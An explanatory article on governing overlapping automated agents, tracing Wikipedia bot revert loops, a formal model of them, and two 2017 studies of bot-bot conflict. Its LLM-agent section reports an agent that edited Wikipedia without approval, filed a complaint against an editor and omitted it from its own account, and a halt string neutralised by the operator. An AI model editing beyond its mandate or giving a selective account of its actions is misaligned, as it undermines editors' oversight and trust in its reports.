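# Governing fleets of well-intentioned automated agents whose mandates overlap

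## Wikipedia's bots, LLM agents and overlapping mandates

An automated agent is a program that carries out a task without a person deciding each step. Many agents acting on the same systems make up a fleet, whether one company owns them all or hundreds of strangers run one each. A fleet can go wrong even when every agent follows a sensible rule, because two sensible rules may require opposite things of the same page, file or setting. One agent then undoes the other's work, the other restores it, and this can continue for days or years. Wikipedia has let automated agents change its articles since 2002 and keeps a public record of their edits. Its volunteer editors have had to decide who may run an agent, what tasks it may do, and who cleans up after it. People who run agents built on large language models now face the same questions.

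### Bots, operators and mandates

Wikipedians call their automated agents bots. A bot edits from its own account, following fixed rules, without a person deciding each edit. Under the English-language Wikipedia's bot policy, an "assisted" editing tool differs from a bot because the user decides whether to make each change, though the tool may find and prepare it. A bot's account name usually ends in "Bot" so that anyone looking at a page can see which edits came from a program.

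Bots mostly do dull work, such as updating statistics, repairing links and removing vandalism. When an editor tags an unsourced claim "citation needed", for example, a bot adds the month and year, which sorts the page into a dated backlog for volunteers to work through. A few bots do much more. Lsjbot, which the linguist Sverker Johansson built, writes whole articles in Swedish and in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines. The Cebuano Wikipedia now has the second-highest number of articles of any Wikipedia but relatively few active users, according to *Wikipedia at 25*, a statistical portrait from the Pew Research Center (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026).

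The policy does not let unsupervised bots make most changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling or converting one regional variety of English into another. A program with a word list cannot reliably tell whether a misspelling is a mistake or part of an accurate quotation.

The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and answers for what it does. To keep that responsibility clear, Wikipedia's policy requires the operator's own account to appear prominently on the bot's user page. The operator must also repair any damage the bot causes. The separation between the two accounts led to a long joke in late 2006, which R. Stuart Geiger recounts in a chapter of the Institute of Network Cultures' *Critical Point of View* (2011). A bot named AntiVandalBot entered the election for the Arbitration Committee, Wikipedia's highest body for settling disputes, with a statement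 pledging neutrality on the ground that "I have no intelligence, I am only lines of code". When another editor deleted the statement, the bot's operator, an administrator called Tawker, had the bot put it back. After a second deletion, Tawker restored it from a personal account. There was little doubt that Tawker was responsible throughout.

A mandate is the task an agent has been given or approved for, together with its limits. On English Wikipedia, a committee of volunteers called the Bot Approvals Group must approve each new task separately, so one bot can have many mandates. In February 2013, for example, Adam Shoreland, an employee of Wikimedia Deutschland in Berlin, submitted a 32nd task application for a bot named Addbot, asking to have it remove some redundant links.

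### Page histories and reverts

Wikipedia's software saves every version of every page in a public history, along with the account that made the edit, the time, and usually a short explanation. Any editor can open an old version and save it as the current one. This is called a revert, and it undoes every edit made since that version.

Researchers call an edit an identity revert when it makes a page exactly match an earlier version. For example, if one bot changes a town's population in an article from 4,000 to 4,200 and a second bot restores 4,000, the third version of the page is identical to the first. A computer can find the match without understanding the text. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) also list two looser definitions in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. A partial revert removes only some of an earlier edit, and a declarative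 revert is one that the editor announces in the edit summary, often with the abbreviation "rv".

A single revert is weak evidence of conflict, because editors also revert to remove vandalism, and Wikipedia's customs encourage them to make bold changes, revert the ones they dislike and then discuss them. Repeated mutual reverts are better evidence of an edit war, at least among human editors, whose disputes were the subject of most early research.

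Wikipedia's default list of recent changes, which volunteers watch for trouble, leaves out edits from accounts with the "bot" flag. This spares the volunteers a flood of routine edits, but it also means fewer people are watching when two bots revert each other.

### A short history

The first bots appeared in 2002. One of them, rambot, turned United States census data into short articles about towns and cities, and most of the encyclopedia's articles on American towns began that way. It made 139,851 edits, which placed it only 167th in Wikipedia's *List of bots by number of edits*. Other early bots were built to fight vandalism. Jeff Nickerson of the Stevens Institute of Technology, who has studied the bots, told Digital Trends that maintainers had grown tired of reverting vandalism by hand. English Wikipedia has had a group that approves bots, in some form, since 2004.

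Maintaining interwiki links was some of the steadiest work that bots did on Wikipedia. An interwiki link leads from an article to the article on the same subject in another language, as from "Japan" on the English Wikipedia to "Japon" on the French. For years each article stored its own list of these links as hidden text. If a subject had articles in n languages, and each linked to all the others, the editions together held n(n − 1) links, or 380 for a subject covered in 20 languages. Adding an article in a 21st language meant editing all 20 existing pages and putting 20 links on the new one. People did this by hand at first. Dozens of bots then took over, all editing the same lists, until a central database called Wikidata made the lists unnecessary in 2013.

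Estimates of how much bots do vary widely. Studies from 2005 and 2006 put their share at 2 to 4 percent of edits at most. According to Geiger's chapter for the Institute of Network Cultures, by the end of that decade bots made about 16 percent of edits to the English edition, around 10 percent to the Japanese and 30 percent to the French, and 17 of the 20 most prolific English editors were bots. In 2019, Nickerson and other researchers carried out the first comprehensive analysis of the bots, counting 1,601 and putting their share at around 10 percent. The newest figure, from Seets and colleagues, is far higher. They report an average of 5.7 edits per second in 2024, nearly 40 percent of them by approved bots, which works out at a little under 200,000 bot edits a day. They do not make clear whether this covers English alone or every language, and the older estimates count different things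 too. The figures therefore can't be used to establish a trend, though they do show that bots make a substantial share of edits.

### Overlapping mandates

Two mandates overlap when they let two or more agents change the same thing. Suppose a hotel tells its night porter to switch off the corridor lights after midnight to save electricity, and tells its security guard to keep the corridors lit. Both instructions are reasonable, but even if the porter and guard each follow theirs perfectly, the lights will go on and off all night because they use the same switch. In a computer system, the equivalent of the switch is shared state, which is anything several agents can read and change, such as a page, a file or a configuration.

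Overlapping mandates cause harm only when they call for different results. If the hotel had told both employees to keep the lights on, the second would have been a backup for the first. The interwiki bots worked on the same lists of links for years, and where they agreed on which articles matched, one could add a link that another had missed.

The porter and the guard would also probably meet by the third night and settle the matter. A simple bot won't notice and resolve a conflict like this unless its operator has programmed it to.

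Geiger and Halfaker use the term "bot-bot conflict" for cases where bots contest the same content because their programs have opposing goals. They separate it from conflict about bots, in which people disagree over what bots should do. Two studies from 2017, theirs and the one they set out to replicate, disagree about how common bot-bot conflict has been on Wikipedia. Conflict about bots has a much longer written record.

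The standard example is HagermanBot, which began work on 3 December 2006, adding signatures to comments whose authors had forgotten to sign. Signing was already the custom, and human editors had long added missing signatures, but only to some comments and sometimes days late. The bot added them every time, immediately. A growing number of editors objected, and the argument widened from a trivial courtesy to the rights and duties of people and programs. It ended with an opt-out for users and a principle that one administrator put as "bots ought to be better behaved than people".

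The dispute over HagermanBot did not require another bot to revert its edits. A search of the page histories for bots undoing each other's edits could therefore miss it altogether, and reprogramming a second bot would not have settled it. Someone who runs a fleet needs to know whether they have a conflict between agents, which calls for a change to the agents' instructions, or a disagreement among people about what an agent should do, which calls for a decision among the people affected.

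### Conflict over task, process and persons

Conflict between bots also has more than one cause. Geiger and Halfaker borrow Hinds and Bailey's typology of conflict in remote human teams. Task conflict is about what needs doing, process conflict is about how to do it, and relationship conflict is about how people treat one another.

Their illustration uses copyrighted images. Wikipedia can show some of these under "fair use", the American legal doctrine that permits limited use without the owner's permission, and editors attach a written rationale to justify each use. If one developer thinks articles should lose any image without a properly formatted rationale, another thinks such images should stay, and each writes a bot accordingly, the bots are in a task conflict. If both developers want the images removed but disagree about what a proper rationale looks like, one bot would remove images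 that the other accepts, which is a process conflict. In a relationship conflict, a developer who is angry with a colleague writes a bot to undo all of the colleague's past edits.

All three conflicts look alike in the page history, where one account removes an image and another restores it. Geiger and Halfaker judge it difficult, if not impossible, to tell the cases apart from the metadata alone. But they need different remedies. The two developers might resolve the process conflict quickly by agreeing on a format. The task conflict needs a ruling on whether the images belong in articles, which neither developer has the authority to make. In the third case, someone needs to switch off the angry developer's bot. Real cases can also combine these types or change from one to another, as when a dispute over formatting turns personal.

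### What changes with LLM agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on enormous quantities of text to continue or answer the text it receives. An LLM agent connects such a model to tools. Given a goal and a description of the situation, the model names an action, such as opening a page or saving an edit. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which picks the next action. The cycle repeats until the model treats the task as finished.

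*TomWikiAssist*, a post on the blog The Wikipedian, describes an agent that edited English Wikipedia in March 2026. The agent was built on Claude, Anthropic's model, and run through OpenClaw, software that lets a model act unattended. It edited pages on AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several articles. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the prose as machine-written, and an editor blocked the account. According to a post on the agent's own blog, reported by Gizmodo, its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia, and it had chosen the articles and made the changes without human approval. That instruction was much less specific than Addbot's 32nd task and barely defined a mandate.

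LLM agents differ from bots most deeply in what determines their behaviour. Anyone who can program can read the source code of a simple rule-following bot and work out what it will do to a given page. An LLM agent's decisions come from a vast table of numbers that no reviewer can read in that way, steered by instructions in ordinary language. The distinction is slightly blurred, since ClueBot NG, an anti-vandalism bot from 2010, also relies on a neural network, trained on past vandalism. But that network only judges whether an edit is vandalism, and the rest of the program is conventional. An LLM agent can rewrite a paragraph, start a new article or open a discussion, and it can attempt the context-dependent work that the bot policy bars unsupervised programs from doing.

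An LLM agent can also explain its actions, whereas a conventional bot's edit summary is a phrase or template that its operator prepared. TomWikiAssist answered editors' questions at length, cited Wikipedia's policies on civility and harassment, and posted what amounted to a formal complaint against an editor. Such answers could help an operator resolve a conflict between two agents, but they come from the same model as the behaviour and need checking like any other output. In its blog post, the agent called the block fair and left out the complaint. It also volunteered the name of its supposed operator, which other editors could not assume was correct.

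Finally, an LLM agent's behaviour can change even if its instructions don't. Many operators use a model run by another company, and an update to that model may change how every agent built on it behaves. Operators can also alter their agents, a problem that already existed with bots. An editor halted TomWikiAssist the first time with a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, but days later the same string had no effect. According to The Wikipedian, the public record of the agent's code showed that the operator had changed it in between.

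Wikipedia's editors have mostly responded by keeping such agents out of articles. A guideline adopted that same month bars LLM-generated text from new and existing articles, though people may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing. Its proposer, Ilyas Lebleu, cited the growing problem of humans and AI agents using LLMs to create content (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, still reported that OpenAI's agents had attempted edits without the disclosure and approval that bots need (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). Wikipedia therefore has two decades of experience with approved bots but very little with approved LLM agents, so evidence about fleets of LLM agents has to come mainly from elsewhere.

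Some of the rules that govern bots would suit LLM agents better than others. A limit on how often an account may undo the same edit applies whatever produced the edit, because it concerns only what reaches the page. Approval after a trial may not work as well, because it assumes that the program will keep behaving as it did in the trial. In the spring of 2026, Wikipedia's editors were divided over how far the existing rules applied to AI agents. Some held that the rule against bot-like editing covered them whatever their technology. Others replied that speed and volume had been the main worry with older bots, and that an LLM agent can do damage while editing no faster than a person.

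## How two well-meant agents keep undoing each other

In a revert loop, agents repeatedly undo each other's changes to the same item. A small model shows how two agents can get into one while both do their jobs correctly. The model depends only on what each agent does to the shared item, so it applies to network routers and cluster-management software as well as Wikipedia's bots.

### A model of the loop

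An agent can be described as a rule, f, that takes the shared item's current state, s, and returns a state, f(s). If f(s) = s, the agent changes nothing, and s is one of its resting states. The hotel's night porter changes "lit" to "dark" and leaves "dark" alone, so "dark" is the porter's only resting state.

We also assume that each agent finishes its work on an item in one visit, so an immediate second visit would change nothing. That is, f(f(s)) = f(s). Mathematicians call such a rule idempotent, and much bot work is like this. For example, a bot that has added the date to a "citation needed" tag won't add it again. An operator who tests such an agent on its own will therefore see it make a change and stop.

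Now a second agent, with rule g, works on the same item. The item can settle only in a state s that both agents leave alone, where f(s) = s and g(s) = s. If there is no such state, at least one agent will change the item whatever state it is in, so it will never settle while both keep running. The hotel corridor has no such state, because the porter leaves it alone only when it is dark and the security guard only when it is lit.

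If nobody else touches the item, the two agents' changes must also alternate. Once the porter has switched the lights off, the porter has nothing more to do until the guard switches them on. Even if one walks past fifty times a night and the other twice, the number of times each has used the switch can differ by at most one.

### A shared resting state is not enough

Two agents can keep undoing each other even when some version of the page would suit both. Suppose an item has three possible states, 0, 1 and 2. Agent A only changes 0 to 1, and Agent B only changes 1 to 0. Both would leave the item alone in state 2, but if it starts at 0 or 1, they will switch it back and forth and never reach 2.

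| State the agent finds | State A leaves behind | State B leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both agents leave an item in state 2 alone, so they share a resting state. But an item that starts at 0 goes to 1 when A runs and back to 0 when B runs, and this repeats forever because neither agent moves an item from 0 or 1 to 2. In the hotel, state 2 might be a dimmed night light. The porter would leave it on because it uses hardly any electricity, and the guard would leave it on because the corridor isn't dark. If neither employee's instructions mention the dimmer, the main lights will still go on and off all night.

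In May 2015, on Wikimedia Commons, the media library that Wikipedia's language editions share, CategorizationBot labelled a screenshot as uncategorised three times, and TaxonBot corrected it each time (Wikimedia Commons, *User talk:CategorizationBot*, 2015). The screenshot's category came from a template, a block of text that many pages can include by name, and CategorizationBot apparently did not count categories added that way. To stop the loop, an editor called Doc Taxon typed the category directly into the page. It seems both bots could leave that version alone, but neither would have produced it. Multichill, who looked after CategorizationBot, later blacklisted the category as well, so that the two bots would stop undoing each other's edits.

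To rule out a loop, two operators therefore need to check that at least one agent leaves the other's results unchanged. If B doesn't change any state that A can leave behind, the item settles as soon as A has run, because A doesn't change its own results either. The agents in the table fail this check in both directions, since A produces 1, which B changes, and B produces 0, which A changes.

Testing agents in pairs can miss a loop that involves three. Suppose an item can be in state 0, 1 or 2, and agent A only changes 0 to 1, B only changes 1 to 2, and C only changes 2 to 0. Any two of these agents will eventually stop making changes. A and B, for example, take an item from 0 to 1 to 2 and then stop. When C also runs, it changes the 2 back to 0 and the sequence repeats, because every state now has an agent that changes it. Testing all 4,950 pairs in a fleet of 100 agents could still miss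 such a loop.

### What keeps a loop going

The agents in the model respond only to the current state, and simple bots are much the same. They keep no record of earlier reverts, so such a bot makes the same correction on its fortieth visit to a page as on its first.

People change tactics sooner than bots do. *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, which Newcomb and Mangane wrote as students in a 2021 research programme at the University of Minnesota, describes editors who tried to change a vote-tally template that a bot, Cyberbot I, also edited. The editors and the bot kept undoing each other's changes. After six edits, one of the editors moved the page to get round the bot.

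A simple bot also doesn't identify whose work it is changing. A bot that tidies links, for example, searches the text for a faulty pattern. The text looks the same whether the pattern is one person's mistake, which needs correcting once, or the output of another bot that will restore it every time.

The operators may not know about each other either. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016), which Geiger and Halfaker set out to replicate, suggests that bots came to disagree because people created and ran them individually, with no formal way to coordinate with other owners. This overstates the lack of coordination on English Wikipedia, where a group approved bots for most of the study period, 2001 to 2010. But reviewers who approve tasks one at a time can easily miss how a new task will interact with one approved years earlier.

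A loop also requires both agents to keep coming back. In March 2013, Addbot undid an enormous number of other bots' edits by removing redundant interwiki links, but it couldn't sustain a loop because it dealt with each page once and finished in under three weeks.

A loop between two agents will be short if somebody sees it early and can stop one of them. Wikipedia's default list of recent changes leaves out bot edits, so the people most likely to notice a loop are those who follow the page or operators who check their own bots' work. Three cases from Geiger and Halfaker's study show that how long a loop lasts depends heavily on whether either group is paying attention. These cases are unusually well documented, though such loops make up a small share of the reverts between bots.

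### Mathbot and FrescoBot

Mathbot maintained 54 alphabetical index pages of mathematicians and mathematical topics. When someone added an article to one of several mathematics categories, Mathbot linked to it from the right index page. FrescoBot corrected editors' mistakes in writing links across the encyclopedia.

On Wikipedia, an editor links to an article by typing its title inside double square brackets. To make the link display different words, the editor adds a vertical bar and those words after the title. Mathbot always used this longer form, even when the words after the bar were the same as the title, so its link to the article on the Greek philosopher Xenocrates contained the name twice. FrescoBot searched for this redundancy and cut the link down to the short form. Mathbot put the long form back at its next daily update.

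The loop ran from April 2010 to October 2012 and included 41 reverts. Each bot changed links from the form the other left alone into the form it left alone itself, so a link that had to be on the list could never stay in either form. Neither bot was malfunctioning. Running FrescoBot on a sample of Mathbot's output before the two began editing the same list would have revealed the conflict immediately.

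It took more than two years for anyone to notice. Part of the reason is surely that the two forms look identical to a reader, who sees the word "Xenocrates" as a link either way. Once somebody raised the matter on a talk page, the bot's developer fixed it. Geiger and Halfaker class the case as a task conflict, because the programs had opposing tasks, but they found no fundamental disagreement between the developers. (A separate dispute, over Mathbot's links to redirects and disambiguation pages, did divide people.)

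### The slower agent sets the pace

The dates let us check whether the model describes what Mathbot and FrescoBot did. The bots reverted each other 41 times from April 2010 to October 2012 (a little over 900 days), which is about once every 22 days. A full cycle takes one revert by each bot, so it lasted about 44 days. Mathbot ran every day, and Geiger and Halfaker report that FrescoBot ran every month or two, so the length of the cycle matches FrescoBot's schedule.

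The model predicts this pattern. When FrescoBot arrives, it shortens the link. Mathbot restores the long form within a day, then finds nothing to change until FrescoBot returns weeks later. If the slower of two agents runs every b days, a loop that lasts D days will contain about 2D/b reverts however often the faster agent runs, so running Mathbot every hour would have left the total almost unchanged. The formula gives about 61 reverts over the period if FrescoBot runs monthly and about 30 if it runs every two months. The actual number falls between these.

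The calculation also helps with an ambiguity in the count. Geiger and Halfaker write that in two of the longest sequences in their data, the bots "each reverted the other 41 times", which would make 82 reverts on a page. For Mathbot and FrescoBot, that would mean a cycle of only 22 days, too short for a bot that returned every month or two. A total of 41 reverts fits that schedule much better.

People usually see the faster agent's version. FrescoBot's short link survived for at most a day or so in each 44-day cycle, so Mathbot's long link was in place around 98 percent of the time. The average gap of 22 days between reverts is misleading, because gaps of a day or less alternated with gaps of about six weeks.

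Bots typically revert each other slowly. Tsvetkova and colleagues found that the average time between successive reverts clustered around one month for pairs of bots, and around two minutes, 24 hours and one year for pairs of people. They give two likely reasons. Bots work through articles systematically, and Wikipedia usually requires them to wait ten seconds between edits, or five when removing vandalism. The first reason is more convincing. A bot that edits every ten seconds can make 8,640 edits a day, so this limit alone would delay its return to a page by a month only if it had about 260,000 other edits to make first. Many of the reverts in the data were not part of loops, so the one-month figure is better evidence of how often bots return to the same material than of how long they contest it.

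### RussBot and Cydebot

Two bots can also work together without trouble until someone changes the information they rely on. RussBot and Cydebot both moved articles between Wikipedia's categories, which group articles by subject. A line in an article's text places it in a category, so moving the article means editing that line.

When a category has two plausible names, editors choose one and put a redirect tag on the other's page, pointing to the chosen name. RussBot looked for categories with such a tag and moved any articles in them to the category the tag pointed to. Cydebot carried out decisions to rename categories. After editors discussed and agreed on a new name, an administrator left an instruction in a set format, and Cydebot moved the articles.

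Until 20 August 2009, articles about games for a Nintendo console belonged in the category "Super NES games". The longer name, "Super Nintendo Entertainment System games", had a redirect tag pointing to the shorter one. That day, editors decided to use the longer name. An administrator told Cydebot to move the articles but forgot to remove the redirect tag. Cydebot moved the articles to the longer name, and RussBot, following the tag, moved them back. Cydebot soon moved them to the longer name again.

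Both programs were working as written, and neither had changed. RussBot's rule depended on a redirect tag and Cydebot's on an administrator's instruction, both outside the article. While the tag and the instruction matched, the article could reach a state that neither bot would edit. When the administrator updated one and not the other, that was no longer possible. A joint test of the bots on 19 August, with that day's settings, would have found nothing wrong.

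This loop was short because RussBot's developer was watching the bot closely. The developer found and removed the leftover tag, then wrote to Cydebot's developer to recommend a change that would prevent a repeat. Geiger and Halfaker call the case a process conflict, which fairly describes the code, but the immediate cause was that a third person forgot to make one edit. An operator who looked only for faults in the two programs would have missed that cause.

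### AnomieBOT and CyberBot II

In July 2016, two Wikipedia bots entered a loop because one had a defect and the other kept repairing the damage. Many Wikipedia references link to web pages that later disappear, so CyberBot II had approval to find these dead links and add a link to a saved copy in the Internet Archive. AnomieBOT had approval to fix broken references.

The two tasks were compatible as designed, because neither bot would have changed a complete reference that had an archive link. But a bug made CyberBot II remove part of a reference when it should have added the archive link. AnomieBOT detected the broken reference and restored it. This recreated the condition that had triggered the bug, so CyberBot II removed part of the reference again.

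The loop affected 15 pages and produced 396 reverts, an average of 26 a page. The article "Foreign relations of the Central African Republic" had 41 in four days, or one every two hours and 20 minutes, which is more than 200 times the rate of Mathbot and FrescoBot. The article on the songwriter Rico Love had 35, and the one on the broadcaster Dougie Vipond had 31. Geiger and Halfaker found no revert war between bots with more reverts per page per day.

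The edit summaries would have misled anyone who relied on them. While a bug was making CyberBot II remove references, its summary still read "Rescuing 1 sources", the message the developer had written for the bot's intended task.

Several Wikipedians reported the problem to CyberBot II's developer, who quickly disabled the bot, fixed the bug, restarted the bot, and posted a short explanation. Mathbot and FrescoBot had gone on undoing each other's edits for more than two years. The difference is probably due partly to speed, since dozens of edits in four days stand out in a page's history, and partly to the kind of damage, since unlike a missing source, a redundant link doesn't matter to readers. It isn't clear from these two cases how much each factor contributed.

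CyberBot II and AnomieBOT also kept reversing each other's edits, though only CyberBot II was at fault. Stopping either bot would have ended the loop, but stopping AnomieBOT would have left the references broken and let CyberBot II damage others with nothing to repair them. The repeated reverts were a nuisance, but they were also the most obvious sign that something was wrong with CyberBot II.

### Xqbot and DarknessBot

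Some exchanges between bots look like loops in a page's history but have a different cause. One much-publicised case involved Xqbot and DarknessBot, which both repaired double redirects. Tsvetkova and her co-authors mentioned them in interviews as an example of bots in conflict.

A redirect is a page that sends the reader to another title. Typing "Obama", for instance, leads to the article "Barack Obama". When someone renames an article, its old title becomes a redirect to the new one. Any other redirects that pointed to the old title become double redirects, which means a reader has to pass through two redirects to reach the article. If page A redirects to B, and B redirects to C, bots repair the double redirect by making A lead straight to C.

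Geiger and Halfaker trace the history of a redirect page called "Japan-United States relations", spelled with a hyphen. It became a redirect in 2008, when an editor renamed the article of that name, replacing the hyphen with a longer dash. In February 2009 another editor put spaces around the dash, so the hyphenated page led to the title without spaces, which in turn led to the title with them. Less than five hours later, Xqbot pointed the hyphenated page straight to the new title. Later in 2009 a third editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot pointed the page back to the title without spaces.

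DarknessBot's edit restored the page to the version before Xqbot's edit, so it counts as a revert by any standard measure. Twenty-four more reverts followed within minutes as related redirects were updated to match. Yet both bots used the same code from pywikibot, a free software library for writing Wikipedia bots, so their rules did not conflict. Either bot could have made both edits.

In the model, Xqbot and DarknessBot both left a redirect alone once it led straight to the article's current title. When an editor renamed the article, both bots had the same new target, and one edit by either was enough to settle the page until somebody renamed the article again. The bots were following people's changing decisions about the title. Even those people were hardly in a dispute, since the renames were months apart and Wikipedia's style guide had changed.

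The cases differ in what would have happened if people had left everything alone. Xqbot and DarknessBot would have stopped after at most one more edit to each redirect. Mathbot and FrescoBot would have continued for as long as their operators kept them running. RussBot and Cydebot would have too, even though a human decision started their conflict, because the administrator's instruction would still have contradicted the old redirect tag.

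A bot can even revert itself while doing useful work. Newcomb and Mangane examined AvicBot, which kept lists of the pages in certain categories. The bot added and removed names as pages entered and left a category, which sometimes made a list identical to an earlier version. Nearly all of the bot's reverted edits were ones it had reverted itself.

An investigator applying this test needs to know what prompted each edit, but the edited page's history may not include that information. The history of "Japan-United States relations" shows Xqbot changing the redirect and DarknessBot changing it back. The two renames that led to those edits happened on the article itself, under a different title.

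## Finding real conflicts in the edit logs

An investigator who knows what prompted each edit can usually tell a loop from routine upkeep, but nobody can investigate hundreds of thousands of reverts individually. Two research teams did large-scale searches of Wikipedia's logs for bot-bot conflict and published opposite conclusions in 2017. Tsvetkova and colleagues reported that bots had undone each other's work for years. Geiger and Halfaker examined much of the same history and judged nearly all of the reverts to be routine work. Both teams detected reverts in the same way but disagreed about which ones count as conflict, and anyone who screens a fleet's logs has to make the same decision.

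### Reverts among 1,549 bots

Tsvetkova's team collected edits to articles in 13 language editions of Wikipedia, from its launch in January 2001 to 2010 or, for some editions, 2011. To find the bots, they started with 6,627 accounts that had bot status or some spelling of "bot" in their names. They then checked the accounts' user pages, partly by program and partly by hand, and kept 1,549 bots, each linked to its owner.

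To find reverts, the team computed a hash of the whole article after every edit. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Identical texts always produce the same hash and different texts almost never do, so a repeated hash in a page's history shows that someone restored an earlier version. The team counted bots with the same owner as one, and excluded editors' reverts of their own work and reverts between a bot and its owner.

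On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average person reverted other people 3 times. But bots also edited far more. Reverts of other bots made up about 0.2 percent of bots' edits, whereas reverts of other people made up 7.9 percent of people's edits. These figures imply that the average bot made roughly 50,000 edits and the average person about 40. Per edit, people reverted each other around 40 times as often as bots did. Tsvetkova's team acknowledged in the paper that the higher count did not mean bots fought more than people.

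The same correction applies between languages. Bots on Portuguese Wikipedia averaged 185 reverts of other bots, compared with 24 on German Wikipedia. These reverts made up 0.6 percent of the bots' edits on Portuguese Wikipedia and 0.4 percent on German Wikipedia, and the team noted that the striking difference disappears after accounting for how much the bots edit.

The number of bot-bot reverts rose throughout the period, while the proportion of bot pairs that had reverted each other in both directions stayed about the same. The team inferred from this that owners had not become quicker at spotting conflicts. This inference holds only if the reverts were conflicts, and the paper contains no analysis of what the bots had changed.

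### Measuring an exchange of reverts

The team described the reverts between each pair of editors with three measures. One of them, latency, is the average base-10 logarithm of the seconds between successive reverts. A gap of one month, which is typical for bots, gives a latency of about 6.4. Logarithms keep a few very long gaps from dominating the average, but they can make a slow loop look faster than it is. If the gaps alternate between one day and 43 days, roughly as they did for Mathbot and FrescoBot, the ordinary average is 22 days, but the latency corresponds to a gap of only six and a half days.

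The other two measures describe who does the reverting. Suppose editor A has reverted editor B a total of *a* times, and B has reverted A *b* times:

- imbalance = |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*)
- reciprocity = number of turning points / (*a* + *b* − 1)

A turning point occurs whenever the next revert comes from the other editor. Five reverts leave room for at most four turning points.

| Who reverts, in order | Imbalance | Turning points | Reciprocity |
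|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, B, A | (3 − 2) / 5 = 0.2 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| A, A, A, A, A | (5 − 0) / 5 = 1 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| A, A, A, B, B | (3 − 2) / 5 = 0.2 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |

The bottom row shows why the team needed both measures. A and B revert each other as evenly as they do in the top row, but they don't take turns.

The team then grouped all pairs with more than five reverts using k-means clustering, which sorts cases into a chosen number of groups by similarity. They settled on four types. The shares below are for English Wikipedia.

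| Type | Pattern | Bot pairs | Human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast unbalanced | One side does most of the reverting, quickly | 20% | 43% |
| Slow unbalanced | One side does most of the reverting, slowly | 28% | 14% |
| Somewhat balanced | Both sides revert, with some turn-taking | 40% | 19% |
| Well balanced | Both sides revert about equally, mostly in turn | 12% | 23% |

"Somewhat balanced" was the most common type for bots in all 13 editions. But the evidence for these groups is weak. One standard test favoured four groups, while another indicated that the data did not cluster well at all. The team said it used the types to compare bots with people and did not claim the groups were natural.

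These measures track a pair of editors across the whole encyclopedia, which is a more serious problem for anyone looking for loops. If bot A corrects one of bot B's links in the article on Estonia, and B later corrects one of A's in the article on Niels Bohr, the two edits count as an exchange even though neither was a response to the other. Suppose two bots maintain the same kind of link across thousands of articles, and each corrects any outdated link it finds. If A makes 70 percent of the reverts between them, in random order, their imbalance will be about 0.4 and their reciprocity about 0.42. Both values are middling, which is how the team defined "somewhat balanced". So the most common pattern among bots is also what one would expect from two bots that share a job.

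Many of the pairs were probably like this. The team traced most of the reverts to bots that maintained interwiki links, such as Xqbot, EmausBot, SieBot and VolkovBot. The same articles also tended to have the most bot-bot reverts in every language, whereas the articles that people fought over usually concerned local matters and differed from one edition to another.

### Reading the cases

Geiger and Halfaker studied seven Wikipedia editions (English, German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese) up to the end of 2016. They compiled a list of 6,522 bot accounts across all languages from current and former bot flags and from categories that editors maintain. The list includes bots such as ArticleGrinder, which a search for "bot" in account names would miss. They found 924,945 bot-bot reverts across all types of pages, including 561,936 in articles.

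They first measured how old an edit was when another bot undid it. The median was 62 days across the seven editions and 138 days in English. This age differs from latency, which is the time between successive reverts. An edit that has stood for months is less likely to be part of a fight, because Wikipedia's rules and decisions change in the meantime, but a slow loop can also leave an edit in place for weeks.

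They then counted how often the same two bots had reverted each other on the same page. In 93.9 percent of cases, the other bot never reverted back. Another 4.5 percent belonged to exchanges that ended after the other bot reverted back once, and only about 1.5 percent belonged to longer exchanges.

This result is compatible with the finding by Tsvetkova's team that 46 percent of bot pairs on English Wikipedia had reverted each other in both directions, against 9 percent of human pairs. Their figure counts pairs of bots over all pages, while this one counts reverts on a single page. The count by page is much more useful for finding loops, since agents in a loop have to keep changing the same item.

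Geiger and Halfaker could not tell from either measurement what the bots were doing, so they read individual cases. They chose some at random from the extremes and the middle of both distributions, and added others they already knew. For each case, they looked at the change, the bots' requests for approval, the talk pages where people might have complained, and the policies in force at the time. Both had been active on Wikipedia for more than ten years. They checked each other's interpretations and sometimes asked other volunteers.

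Geiger and Halfaker used edit summaries to get from single cases to half a million reverts. English Wikipedia requires bots to leave informative summaries, and a bot usually repeats the same wording for the same task. They wrote more than 60 text patterns, each matching one kind of work, and used them to sort the reverts in bulk. They then inspected what the bots had changed in a random sample for each kind of work in each language, taking 100 reverts from groups of up to 10,000 and 1 percent of larger groups. This helped them find mistakes, such as an early pattern that treated any summary containing an interwiki link as link upkeep, even though some bots included links to their own edition while doing other work. After each correction, they went back to the reverts that were still unsorted.

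Upkeep of interwiki links and double redirects accounted for 95.8 percent of the reverts in articles.

### From 561,936 reverts to 3,007

Geiger and Halfaker give two estimates of how many reverts were real conflicts. The cautious one is "no more than 4%". It counts every revert that they had identified as a conflict, that had "revert" in its summary, or that matched none of their patterns. Together these came to 3.5%.

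The lower estimate, about 0.5 percent, adds a filter that keeps a revert only if the same two bots reverted each other more than once on that page and the edit it undid was less than 180 days old. (One sentence in the paper states the time condition backwards, but the results table has it right.) The researchers then removed the reverts whose summaries matched a routine task.

| Reverts that remain | Number | Share of all bot-bot reverts in articles |
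|---|---|---|
| All bot-bot reverts in articles | 561,936 | 100% |
| Same pair, same page, more than once | 33,832 | 6.0% |
| Undone edit less than 180 days old | 30,642 | 5.5% |
| Not matched to a routine task | 3,007 | 0.5% |

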